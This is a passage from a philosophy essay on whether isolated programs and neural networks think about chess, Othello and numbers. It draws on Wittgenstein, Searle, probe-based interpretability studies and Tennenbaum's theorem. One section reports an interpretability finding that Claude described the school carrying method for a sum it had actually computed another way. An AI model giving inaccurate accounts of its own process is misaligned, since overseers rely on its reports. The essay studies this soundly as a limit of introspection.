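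Wittgenstein had made a similar point forty years earlier. In a remark from December 1929 that Gustafsson (2014) quotes, he said that he couldn't tell by looking at the pieces of wood which were pawns and which were rooks, because a pawn is "the sum of rules for its moves". He added that a square is a piece too, so players can also do without a wooden board. Two people who play by post share one game through their letters, though each has a separate board, and blindfold players play with no board in front of them.

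Chess is therefore unlike most things that computers simulate. A simulated storm isn't a storm, because a storm is made of wind and water and the computer produces only numbers. A game of chess doesn't have to be made of any particular material, so a computer that simulates a game has actually produced one. Nobody suggests that two people playing on a website are only simulating chess. The endless chess player has pieces in the same sense that their game does, although no people are playing.

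### Two games with the same structure

Suppose Ann and Bob take turns to pick numbers from 1 to 9, and neither may pick a number that has already gone. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Only eight sets of three will do: 1-5-9, 1-6-8, 2-4-9, 2-5-8, 2-6-7, 3-4-8, 3-5-7 and 4-5-6. These are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals of this magic square:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
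| **9** | **5** | **1** |
| **4** | **3** | **8** |

Ann picks 5 and Bob picks 7. Ann picks 2, which forces Bob to take 8. Ann then picks 4 and threatens to win with either 6 or 9, and Bob can take only one. On the square, Ann has the centre and both left-hand corners, a familiar winning position in noughts and crosses. In every possible game, picking a number is the same as marking a square.

Most people would still call noughts and crosses and the number game two games, because they can see a threat in the first but have to add in the second. Suppose a sealed program plays against itself using nine memory cells and a list of the eight winning sets. Nothing in the program makes the cells represent squares rather than numbers. If a different program added its numbers and compared the total with 15, there would be somewhat more reason to say it was playing the number game. But a person could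 also play noughts and crosses by adding numbers from a magic square, so the program's method doesn't settle which game it is playing.

The most sensible answer is that the program with the list is playing a game that people play in two forms. Asking which form it is playing is a bit like asking whether a game stored on a computer has wooden or plastic pieces. This answer wouldn't work for Fodor's program, which could be simulating either chess or a war, because a war needs soldiers and a simulation has none. But a program whose processing has the structure of chess meets every requirement of the rules. A program still plays chess if its board is the mirror image of the usual one, with the king and queen swapped and castling reversed to match, whereas the traveller with the ambiguous directions would have ended up in the wrong street.

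A drawback of this answer is that if the program is playing both forms at once, it isn't thinking about the *number* 5 when it takes the cell we label 5. Nothing it does depends on 5 being odd or one more than 4. It can be right about which cells win without having any thoughts about arithmetic.

### Yells and stamping

In section 200 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines two people from a tribe that has no games who sit down at a board and go through the moves of a game of chess, with all the thoughts and feelings that chess players have. If we saw them, he says, we would say they were playing chess. He then supposes that they yell and stamp their feet instead, in a way that suitable rules would translate into a game of chess. He asks whether we would still want to call this playing a game, and what right we would have to do so.

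The endless chess player resembles the two people who yell and stamp, since the voltages in a chip look no more like chess than stamping does. If a pawn is the sum of the rules for its moves, looks shouldn't matter. It should matter whether a different yell would have led to suitably different stamps, which is the test that Putnam's rock failed. If the two people are performing a fixed dance that somebody has matched with a famous game, the translator has supplied the chess. The endless chess player passes the test because it works out each move from the stored position.

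People can follow the rules of chess without playing the game. In a 1969 article, Hubert Schwyzer imagined people who go through the moves of chess as a religious rite. They break none of the rules, but it would make no sense to ask them who won. The rules define checkmate, but they don't make anyone want to achieve it.

A program that makes random legal moves for both sides is much like Schwyzer's worshippers. The endless chess player, by contrast, searches for moves that bring the side to move closer to checkmating the other, which gives it at least a minimal aim. It would be difficult to explain why the program searches so hard if each side were really trying to lose and always chose badly.

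### Insisting on the rules

John Haugeland thought that even a player who follows the rules and tries to win may lack something that chess requires. *Having Thought* (1998) collects his main essays on this, and *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* discusses the view. Haugeland treats chess as the standard example of a domain that exists because people hold things to certain standards. Players need *mundane skills*, which include recognising a rook, moving it and coping with an opponent. They must also be able to tell whether what happens on the board meets the standards of chess, and refuse to accept it if it doesn't. A player who comes back from the toilet and finds her bishop on a square of the wrong colour checks the score sheet, accuses someone or abandons the game.

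Many chess programs will keep playing from an impossible position. Suppose a stray particle adds a second white king to the endless player's stored position. One version of the program goes on scoring moves. Another checks the position after each move, finds it impossible, and rebuilds it from a list of the moves so far. The version with the check does a little of what Haugeland asks. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which builds on his work and that of Wilfrid Sellars, also makes this kind of resilience a condition of really following a rule. But it requires a social side to rules too, which checking cannot supply.

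Haugeland required the player to be *committed* to the game, and he would have denied that a checking routine amounts to commitment. But his condition seems too strong for individual players. A seven-year-old who doesn't notice an illegal move, or notices and doesn't mind, is still playing chess, though badly. Perhaps somebody has to insist on the rules for there to be a game of chess at all, but not every player has to.

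Searle's doubts about chess programs are more basic. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Searle discussed it two years later in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The blog post *jon searle i married a computer* (2002) reproduces a passage in which he says that Deep Blue has only meaningless symbols, which its programmers use to represent positions and moves. For all the computer knows, they could stand for "baseball plays or dance steps or numbers or nothing at all". The blogger responds by asking whether a player's visual cortex is supposed to be aware of what chess is.

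Searle's examples are weaker than they look. The Six-Day War fits most games of chess badly, and real baseball would fit them just as badly. Someone could invent a dance whose steps match the moves of chess, but then the dancers would be doing what Wittgenstein's people do with yells and stamping, and we could translate the dance back into chess. A program can always be read as working with numbers, but if those numbers have exactly the structure of chess, it is playing chess in numbers, much as people do when they play by post.

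In May 1999 The New York Review of Books printed an exchange between Kurzweil and Searle. Kurzweil had written that one could describe Deep Blue as thinking through the consequences of each move, while Kasparov was the one without much time to think. Searle replied that Kurzweil was confusing simulating a mental process with duplicating it, since a pocket calculator gives the same answers as Searle, or better ones, without going through the same conscious thoughts. That is a fair point about consciousness, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue wasn't playing chess, because a simulated game is still a game. Searle can therefore accept that Deep Blue played chess and deny that it had any thoughts, a denial that rests on the same reasoning as his Chinese Room.

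### The queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett's "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977) reports a programmer's remark about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because one could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program, at any level, had the content "I should get my queen out early".

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what could make such a remark true, and describes several quite different programs:

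- One considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. Its scoring rewards aggression, which suits the middle of the game. Few early moves are aggressive, so it soon reaches the queen.
- Another tries to control the centre, with poor tactics. Good opponents exploit this, and the queen has to come out to protect the knights. Here, Cummins says, the goal is the opponent's.
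- A third has an instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. It *carries out* this instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

Cummins denies that the program with the instruction believes it should bring out its queen, though the programmer believed it. But the program does represent the current position and can use that representation as a premise when it works out a move. He thinks this is at least close to what a belief requires.

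His distinction fits the endless chess player well. The program can have a state that is about the white queen and a threat to it, because it stores the position and draws conclusions from it. But the rules of chess may appear only in the routine that lists legal moves. If so, the program can think about positions but not about chess as a game. It has no state with which to wonder, as a person can, whether stalemate should count as a draw or why people spend their time on chess.

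Cummins's second program needs an opponent, which a sealed process can provide if, like the endless player, it plays both sides. If White's bad tactics and Black's good replies regularly drag out the white queen, everything that explains this is inside the computer. Chess differs here from a journey or a meal, because a process can contain the whole environment that its plans are about.

### Boards that nobody put there

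We know that a hand-written chess program stores the position because a programmer wrote it to do so. A neural network starts with random numbers, which training then adjusts, so nobody decides whether or how it will keep track of a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello. Each move in Othello has to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, each written as one of 60 "words" such as C4. It didn't include the fact that there was a board, that C4 was next to C5 or that discs could change colour. After training on 20 million random legal games, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the team left out every game that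 began with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02% on test games that included them, which the network couldn't have memorised.

To look for a board inside the network, the researchers used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. These probes read whether a given square was black, white or empty. The best ones were wrong on 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights was wrong on about 26%. The low error rate therefore didn't come only from the probes' own computation.

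Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so the team then changed the internal activity until the probe indicated a different disc on one square. The network's predictions of legal moves for the altered board contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the change. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is probably the best evidence in the study, since the network can't have learned to handle those boards from examples of them.

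The team had found that a *linear* probe, which only adds up activity with fixed weights, did badly. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network tracks pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, and these labels swap every turn. With those labels, a linear probe worked, and adding a single vector to the internal activity changed what the network treated as the position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this to show that the board representation causally determines the output. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer version of the network.

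*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how much of an Othello board one could predict without working out which discs change colour. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, which was below that level, so its accuracy was no evidence that the model represented the board. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6% and covered 92% of the gap between that level and a perfect score. A linear probe can therefore fail, as it did with the researchers' own way of describing the board. The description that passed is one most Othello players wouldn't think of.

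### A board or a bag of rules

Researchers disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a single board. In the 2024 post "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", jylin04, Adam Karvonen and two colleagues argued that it relies on many local rules, each covering a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for such rules in individual neurons, although the paper describes the network as updating its board and then using that board to predict legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the experiment with seven families of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence for a learned board.

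These findings can be reconciled, since the rules of Othello are themselves local. A move changes discs only along lines through one square, so many small rules could together keep an accurate board up to date. The important question is whether these small rules all update one record that later steps use, or whether each produces its own predictions, which agree only when the games look familiar.

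Karvonen trained language models on chess games written as lists of moves. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), simple linear probes could read the positions of the pieces and the strength of the players from the models' activations. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark of 10 million games in which a network has to state the complete position after every move.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tried to make such networks play illegal moves. They trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the most data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Each network then played an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply, and every network made illegal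 moves. One of the most robust, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move in a little under 40% of games that started normally and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

The attack meant to confuse their probe sometimes led networks trained on many games to make illegal moves. In those cases, the board that the probe read off usually showed that the move was illegal, so the networks contained the information but mostly didn't use it. The changes that would have improved the probe's reading also had almost nothing in common with those that would have improved the next move, which supports this conclusion.

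This is good evidence against concluding that a network thinks with a board because a probe found one in it. It is less decisive about whether the networks use a board at all, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where a network has nearly finished choosing its move, while the Othello experiments changed the activity in earlier layers too. Illegal moves don't show that a player isn't thinking about chess either, since children make them when they are learning to castle. But a child who is shown the board can usually see what is wrong. These networks tend to fail when the position is unfamiliar, which suggests that what they have learned is only partly about chess and partly about the kind of games people play.

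### Looking ahead, and changing its mind

Thinking about a move usually means considering what would happen next. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves, but they studied the network alone, which receives the current position and proposes a move in one pass.

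In one of the team's puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then mates on h4. The team ran the network on a puzzle like this and replaced its activity at one square with activity from a slightly different position. In the middle layers, h4 mattered far more than most squares, even though no piece would move there until White's second move. Across 22,500 puzzles, interfering with the square of White's second move typically cut the odds of the right answer by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. A probe predicted that move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a random network.

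The puzzles were hard ones that Leela solves, so the result doesn't show that it looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both sides' moves, though the traces of the seventh were faint. Cruz also found that the network considers alternative lines of play. Interfering with the squares needed for one line often made it choose the other. How the network did this varied a good deal with the type of position.

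Leela sometimes finds the winning move in a middle layer but plays a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reads off the move that each layer would have chosen and identifies 8,648 puzzles where this happened, nearly half of which ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working as usual, but the last layers favoured safer moves. When this bias was weakened, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

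This matters for an isolated process because a real network represents a line of play and uses it internally, but never plays it. Someone who watched only the moves would conclude that Leela had missed the mate. But Leela, like the unplugged chess program, has a route to an output, so the case is no problem for restricted functionalism.

The closest real system to the endless chess player is probably AlphaZero, which DeepMind gave the rules of chess and trained on games against itself, with no human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network, such as threats and king safety. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people *didn't* already have. They extracted some from AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them, and the grandmasters then did better on new positions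 of the same kind. They could use what they had learned at an ordinary board, which is hard to explain unless the network's states were about chess in some sense.

### Finding a chess player in a sealed box

Sloman and Chrisley pointed out that an observer might be unable in practice to identify a detached process. It has no output, and *decompiling* it, or recovering a readable program from the machine's low-level activity, might be too difficult, depending on the tools available. The designer could still know that the process was running and what it was doing, because she had built it.

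The designers of a chess-playing neural network know what games they trained it on, but they can't say how it represents a position, or whether it does, without examining its internals. Probes let people find this out without reverse-engineering the whole network. If the network runs in an isolated process, people could copy the process's memory and examine the copy, which would leave the process isolated.

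Training a probe requires labels. For Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues worked out the true position at thousands of moments from the moves they had typed in. An investigator who finds a sealed process with no record of its moves would have to guess that it was playing chess, guess which changes in memory were moves, reconstruct the positions, and then test the probe on games she hadn't used to train it. If the probe worked, and did far better than one trained on a random network, that would be very good evidence. She should then change a piece in a copy of the process and check that the next moves changed to suit.

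A probe does assume an interpretation, since the investigator chooses what it looks for. But she doesn't choose whether the probe succeeds. A probe can't distinguish between interpretations that have the same structure. If she probes the noughts-and-crosses program for "the centre is mine", her labels and results will be identical to those for "I hold the 5". This is harmless for the game itself, since both interpretations describe the same play.

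It does matter if she wants to know whether the process is thinking about a particular game. Suppose the endless chess player happens to reach the position in which Kasparov resigned his last game against Deep Blue. A perfect probe would show every piece in its place, and the process might well be thinking about how Black could avoid losing, but it wouldn't be thinking about Kasparov.

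## Mathematics: thinking about objects that cause nothing

The endless chess player can't think about Kasparov because nothing connects it to him. But children can think about the number 28, even though nothing connects anybody to it in the way that light and sound connect people to a chess champion.

### Benacerraf's problem

Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, compared two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
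- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

A perfect number equals the sum of the smaller numbers that divide it, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. The sentence about cities and the sentence about numbers seem to have the same form. The first is true because certain cities exist and are older than New York, so the second should be true because certain numbers, such as 28, 496 and 8,128, exist and are greater than 17. On the usual view, these numbers have no location and no effects.

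Benacerraf also thought that knowledge requires causal contact. If Hermione knows that the black lump in her hand is a truffle, then its being a truffle helps to explain why she believes it. He held a causal theory of reference as well. Together these views make it hard to see how anyone could know that 28 is perfect, or even refer to 28. He complained that philosophers could explain either mathematical truth or mathematical knowledge, but not both. He didn't conclude that nobody knows any arithmetic.

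If the causal requirement applies to numbers, the Goldbach searcher can't think about primes, but neither can people, so its isolation puts it at no special disadvantage. If handling three apples or climbing three stairs gives people an indirect route to the number 3, it is hard to see why storing three formulas in a list couldn't do the same for the searcher, since the length of the list affects what it does next.

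Many philosophers prefer not to apply the requirement of causal contact to mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* reports that W. D. Hart and David Lewis both treated mathematics as a counterexample to the requirement. Lewis's reason was that causal contact makes our beliefs depend on the facts, so that if the lump had been coal, Hermione would have believed something else. But 28 had to be a perfect number, so causal contact isn't needed to make our belief depend on that fact. John Burgess and Gideon Rosen added that causal theories of names mostly explain how a name passes from one speaker to another, and leave open how the thing first got its name.

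Hartry Field restated the problem in 1989 without mentioning causes. Mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are nearly always true, if numbers exist, and this can hardly be luck. Proofs explain how mathematicians get from true axioms to true theorems, but not why they accept true axioms. If a mathematician wrote the Goldbach searcher, its axioms are true because she typed in ones she believed, and we still have to explain why her beliefs are true. If random copying errors assembled the searcher, its axioms are true by luck, and most people would deny that it *knows* its theorems. It could still be thinking about numbers, since a guess can be about numbers even if it is right only by luck.

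One could also avoid the problem by saying that a statement of arithmetic is true if it follows from the axioms. This would suit the searcher, which only derives formulas. Benacerraf objects that such views don't explain why following from some axioms should count as being *true*. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, illustrates how a statement could be true without following from the axioms. If the conjecture is false, a long enough calculation will find an even number that isn't such a sum, and the standard axioms are enough to carry out that calculation and refute the conjecture. So if those axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, it must be true.

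### Symbols used for counting

Sloman proposed that a symbol refers to a number, for a given system, if it belongs to a class of symbols that the system manipulates "in a manner characteristic of counting, adding, etc." This condition doesn't mention contact between the system and the number. He thought it was very close to the core of a young child's understanding, since a child begins with a memorised sequence of words and uses it to count things.

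The condition is too broad. A computer steps through its memory by adding 1 to an address, but the address stands for a location, not a number. Similarly, a postman knows that 502 comes two after 500, but "500" on a letter refers to a house. It helps to require that the system use the symbol to keep track of how many things there are. The searcher meets this stricter condition if it keeps count of the formulas it has derived.

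Smith's *Wittgenstein on Mathematics and Games* describes a harder test, a game that Wittgenstein invented. The players write down a number such as 7,368 and try to get close to it by multiplying its digits in any order, using each as often as they like. For instance, 7 × 7 × 3 × 6 × 8 = 7,056, which is 312 short. Suppose somebody learned to multiply only to play this game. When she writes 21 × 8 = 168, has she found out that 21 times 8 is 168? Wittgenstein thought the only thing missing was an application, meaning a use of the equation to infer one non-mathematical statement from another. By Sloman's condition nothing is missing, because she multiplies the same way everybody else does.

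Sloman seems closer to the truth about this player. If she took a job in a shop, she wouldn't have to learn multiplication again, only what to multiply. Smith also finds difficulties in Wittgenstein's answer. A tiler uses 2 × 3 = 6 to order tiles and a bookmaker uses it to work out odds, yet they presumably aren't using two different equations. We can use an abacus to get from one everyday statement to another, but seven beads pushed to one side don't state anything a person could deny. A false multiplication in the game is only a bad move, and the game has no way to write that 21 × 8 is *not* 148. The Goldbach searcher comes closer to stating something than the abacus or the game does, because its language includes "not" and it can treat a formula and its negation as conflicting.

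The searcher contains two sets of number symbols. It uses the first set to count its formulas and find its place in memory. The second set appears in the formulas themselves, to which the searcher applies rules of inference. Sloman's condition clearly covers the first set, but Goldbach's conjecture is about whatever the second set stands for. The condition covers the second set too if deriving "2 + 2 = 4" step by step from the axioms counts as adding, which it plausibly does. It is less clear what covers a phrase like "every even number", because nobody can count or add all the even numbers.

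### Numbers larger than every number

The searcher can't go through every number, so its axioms have to settle what "every number" covers. The usual axioms, those of *Peano arithmetic*, include x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, similar rules for multiplication, and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. In the *first-order* version, the one logicians usually mean, induction covers only properties that can be expressed in the system's symbols.

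These axioms are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they are also true of collections with a different structure, called *non-standard models*. To see how one arises, add a new name, *c*, to the language, along with endlessly many new axioms:

*c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2, *c* > 3, …

Any finite selection of these axioms is true of the ordinary numbers if *c* is large enough. If the largest number in the selection is 1,000, *c* can be 1,001. The *compactness theorem* of logic states that if every finite part of a set of first-order statements has a model (a structure in which those statements are true), the whole set has one. So the full set of axioms has a model, and it contains an element *c* that is larger than every ordinary number. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) uses this argument to introduce such models.

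The model must also contain other giants, such as *c* + 1 and *c* − 1. You can keep subtracting 1 from *c* forever without reaching an ordinary number. Either *c* or *c* + 1 is even, and half of it is another giant. Induction doesn't exclude these giants, because the system's symbols can't express the property that would exclude them, which is being reachable from 0 by repeatedly adding 1.

The shuffled meanings in Putnam's permutation argument changed only which object filled each place in a structure. Here even the structure isn't fixed. Adding axioms wouldn't fix it, since the same argument with *c* works if we begin with every truth about the ordinary numbers that the language can state.

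A statement follows from first-order axioms exactly when it is true in all of their models. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but doesn't follow from the axioms, then some non-standard model contains an even number, larger than every ordinary number, that isn't the sum of two primes. A program that only derives consequences from the axioms therefore searches for statements true in all these models. Nothing in its search favours the ordinary numbers, even though those are the ones its programmers care about.

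Many philosophers exclude the giants by extending induction to every *set* of numbers, including sets nobody can describe. This works, but it requires understanding "every set of numbers", which Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, think is much more problematic than the idea of a number. A program would also have to handle talk of sets through more rules of inference.

### Tennenbaum's theorem

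Halbach and Horsten offer a different solution, based on what people do with numbers. "Numbers are something we can calculate with," they write, and nobody can calculate with the giants, as Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959. His theorem states that no program can compute either addition or multiplication in a countable non-standard model of Peano arithmetic. A model is *countable* if its elements can be labelled with ordinary numbers, so that a program can work on the labels.

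The proof, which Smith (2014), in *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, gives in full, goes roughly like this for addition:

1. A number can store a set through its prime factors. Call 2 prime number 0, 3 prime number 1, 5 prime number 2, and so on. Then 110, which is 2 × 5 × 11, stores the set {0, 2, 4}.
2. An ordinary number above 0 has only finitely many prime factors, but infinitely many ordinary primes can divide a giant. Every non-standard model turns out to contain a giant *c* that stores an undecidable set, meaning one for which no program can always tell whether a given number belongs to it.
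3. Suppose a program could add in the model. To find out whether 1 is in the set, it would need to know whether 3 divides *c*. It could try one element *e* after another until it found that *c* was equal to *e* + *e* + *e*, or to that sum plus 1, or to that sum plus 2. The axioms guarantee that it would find one.
4. It could do the same for every other prime. It would then be able to decide a set that no program can decide, so no such program exists.

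Horsten, in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen* (2012), concludes that the principles we accept, combined with our use of a method for adding, determine what our arithmetical words refer to. The words then fit only models with the structure of the ordinary numbers. Counting isn't enough, because a program can also compute the next element in some non-standard models.

Horsten's account suits machines surprisingly well, because it doesn't require a child to know that her method of adding always works, or to have the idea of a method, so long as she follows it. A sealed program with the Peano axioms and a routine for adding seems to meet the same conditions. The structure also settles a question that was open for the stroke-doubling machine. If a program adds by joining strings of strokes and accepts x + 0 = x, then 0 has to be the empty string, because joining any other string changes the result.

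One difficulty is that the program adds only numerals, which name ordinary numbers even in a non-standard model, so its sums are correct there too. The model's extra, larger elements have no numerals, so the adding routine never operates on them. Halbach and Horsten noticed a version of this difficulty and therefore concluded that the numbers people calculate with *are* numerals of some suitable kind, whether Roman, Arabic or binary. On this view, there are no unnamed numbers. The view is less odd when applied to a sealed program than to people, who usually think of numerals as names for something else.

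### Whether "computable" already assumes the numbers

Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, don't think the theorem can help anyone who doubts that we have the ordinary numbers in mind. The theorem relies on the term "computable", and a function is computable if a computer could always produce its value in a finite number of steps. Someone who worries that "finite number" might also cover nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number, will have the same worry about "computable".

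Button and Smith compare the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem with a simpler one. It is easy to prove that a model has the structure of the ordinary numbers if each of its elements has only finitely many elements below it. People learn to count backwards, and see that they always reach 0. But nobody would offer this argument to a doubter, because it uses the word "finitely". Button and Smith think the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem fails for the same reason, although its defenders seem to have noticed the flaw only in the simpler one.

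Halbach and Horsten tried to avoid this by appealing to computing as a practical skill with symbols, which people had before they had any theory of it. Button and Smith answer that in practice people add only fairly small numbers, and that what they could do "in principle" means what they could do given any finite amount of time. Carrara, Plebani and Martino also reject Horsten's account in *Computability, Finiteness and the Standard Model of Arithmetic*. They think that people single out the numbers through a basic intuition of what finite means.

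Horsten replies that he never meant to refute a sceptic. He assumes that people do refer to the ordinary numbers and asks how they do so. He thinks that at some point we have to rely on the language we already speak.

Button and Smith's objection seems right about attempts to explain our own grasp of the numbers from scratch, but it has less force when the question is about a machine. Smith allows that we can sensibly ask what some aliens are talking about, since we can use our own mathematics to describe them. We can do the same with a sealed program. We know what "finite" means, or at least we aren't asking the program to teach us, so we can say that its additions end after finitely many steps. On a reading with giants, the program would therefore be talking about some numbers it couldn't add. That is a reason to prefer the ordinary reading, but only if we ignore the limits of the program's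 memory, as Fodor did in his answer to Kripke.

In *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, Pakhomov (2022) rewrote Peano arithmetic with different basic symbols, so that each version can define everything in the other, and found a non-standard model in which a program can compute the new basic operations. So Tennenbaum's theorem depends on which operations one treats as basic. This probably doesn't undermine Horsten's argument, because children learn methods for adding and computers contain them, and neither use Pakhomov's operations. Pakhomov also proved that no such rewriting yields a computable non-standard model for the complete set of truths about the ordinary numbers.

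### How neural networks add

An engineer can point to the routine a calculator uses to add. A neural network learns to add from examples, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it learned.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 comes to 7. The network learned to treat each number as an angle and to add by turning, much as one adds hours on a clock face. This is a real method, and it gave the right answers for pairs of numbers the network had never seen. But if the network's states are about anything mathematical, they are about remainders rather than ordinary numbers. In this system 112 + 1 = 0, while the Peano axioms for ordinary numbers don't allow 0 to come after any number.

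Language models learn something messier. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that three medium-sized models arranged the numbers from 0 to 99 roughly along a spiral. Distance along the spiral represented a number's size, and the angles represented properties such as its last digit. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that individual neurons did much of the arithmetic in several models, each following a crude rule, such as becoming active when the answer lay in a certain range. They found neither a single tidy procedure nor a memorised table of sums.

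*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated that the sum was somewhere in the nineties, while others, working at the same time, used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Claude combined these results to answer 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

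Claude presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add in some other way that nobody wrote down, so its description is poor evidence of how it adds. This doesn't mean Claude wasn't thinking about numbers, because people are also bad at reporting how they do mental arithmetic. Someone who "just sees" that 36 and 59 make 95 may describe the school method if a teacher presses her.

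The same study has more direct evidence of what the states are about. The part that combined a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in text that wasn't about sums. In one case, Claude was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, but nobody had asked Claude to add. This is the kind of use outside mathematics that Wittgenstein asked for, and it makes it harder to say, as Dretske did of ordinary computers, that only the users are adding.

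On Horsten's account, though, Claude's mental arithmetic may not be enough. He holds that someone has fully mastered the method only if they can add any two numbers. Combining a rough estimate with a last digit works for 36 and 59, but it would leave most of the digits undetermined in a sum of two fifty-digit numbers. Claude can also write a sum out column by column, and that method has no fixed limit. This school method may therefore be what best connects Claude with the ordinary numbers, when Claude carries it out on the page rather than just describing it.

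### A proof too long to read

If handling sums in the right way is evidence of thinking about numbers, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might seem much better evidence. Levent Alpöge published his and Claude's proof as computer code, without a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes its 17 million lines as probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checking programs, which found every step valid. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

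The checkers can't detect a flawed statement like the one Karazoupis labelled as Goldbach's conjecture. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that experts would have to check the statement themselves. This is much less work than reading the proof, because the hypothesis is short to state. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, the next day, two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis.

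A valid proof is little evidence by itself that its author understood it. A typist could copy all 17 million lines without understanding any of them, and a program that tried every possible proof in order would eventually find this one. But even a proof of only 1,000 steps, with two possible moves at each, would give the program about 10³⁰¹ sequences to try. No blind search could produce a proof millions of lines long, so something must have guided the choice of steps.

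Part of that guidance came from Alpöge. By his account, he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The finished code doesn't record who had which idea, so judging Claude's understanding requires looking at how the proof came about. A good suggestion late in a hard argument is better evidence of understanding than the millions of routine lines, because it depends on seeing what the argument still needs.

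### What counts as understanding a proof

Two people might both know that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. One added them on a calculator. The other noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on all make 101, and that there are 50 such pairs. Only the second person can see why the answer is 5,050, and she can work out the sum from 1 to 1,000 in her head.

Mathematicians mostly want proofs that give them this second kind of knowledge. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked more than a thousand cases. William Thurston argued in 1994 that people who disliked the proof seldom doubted the theorem, but wanted to understand it as well.

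AI has made this a much more urgent concern. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, called in June for action on the challenges that AI poses for research. Michael Harris, who helped write it, describes the primary goal of mathematics as "to expand human understanding" in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). In September, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists went further in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a stand-in for the real goal, understanding.

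The medallists' complaint is about what mathematics is for, so one can accept it without denying that an AI system such as Claude understands its proofs. If the goal is human understanding, a machine that understood the Riemann hypothesis perfectly but explained it to nobody would do nothing to advance that goal.

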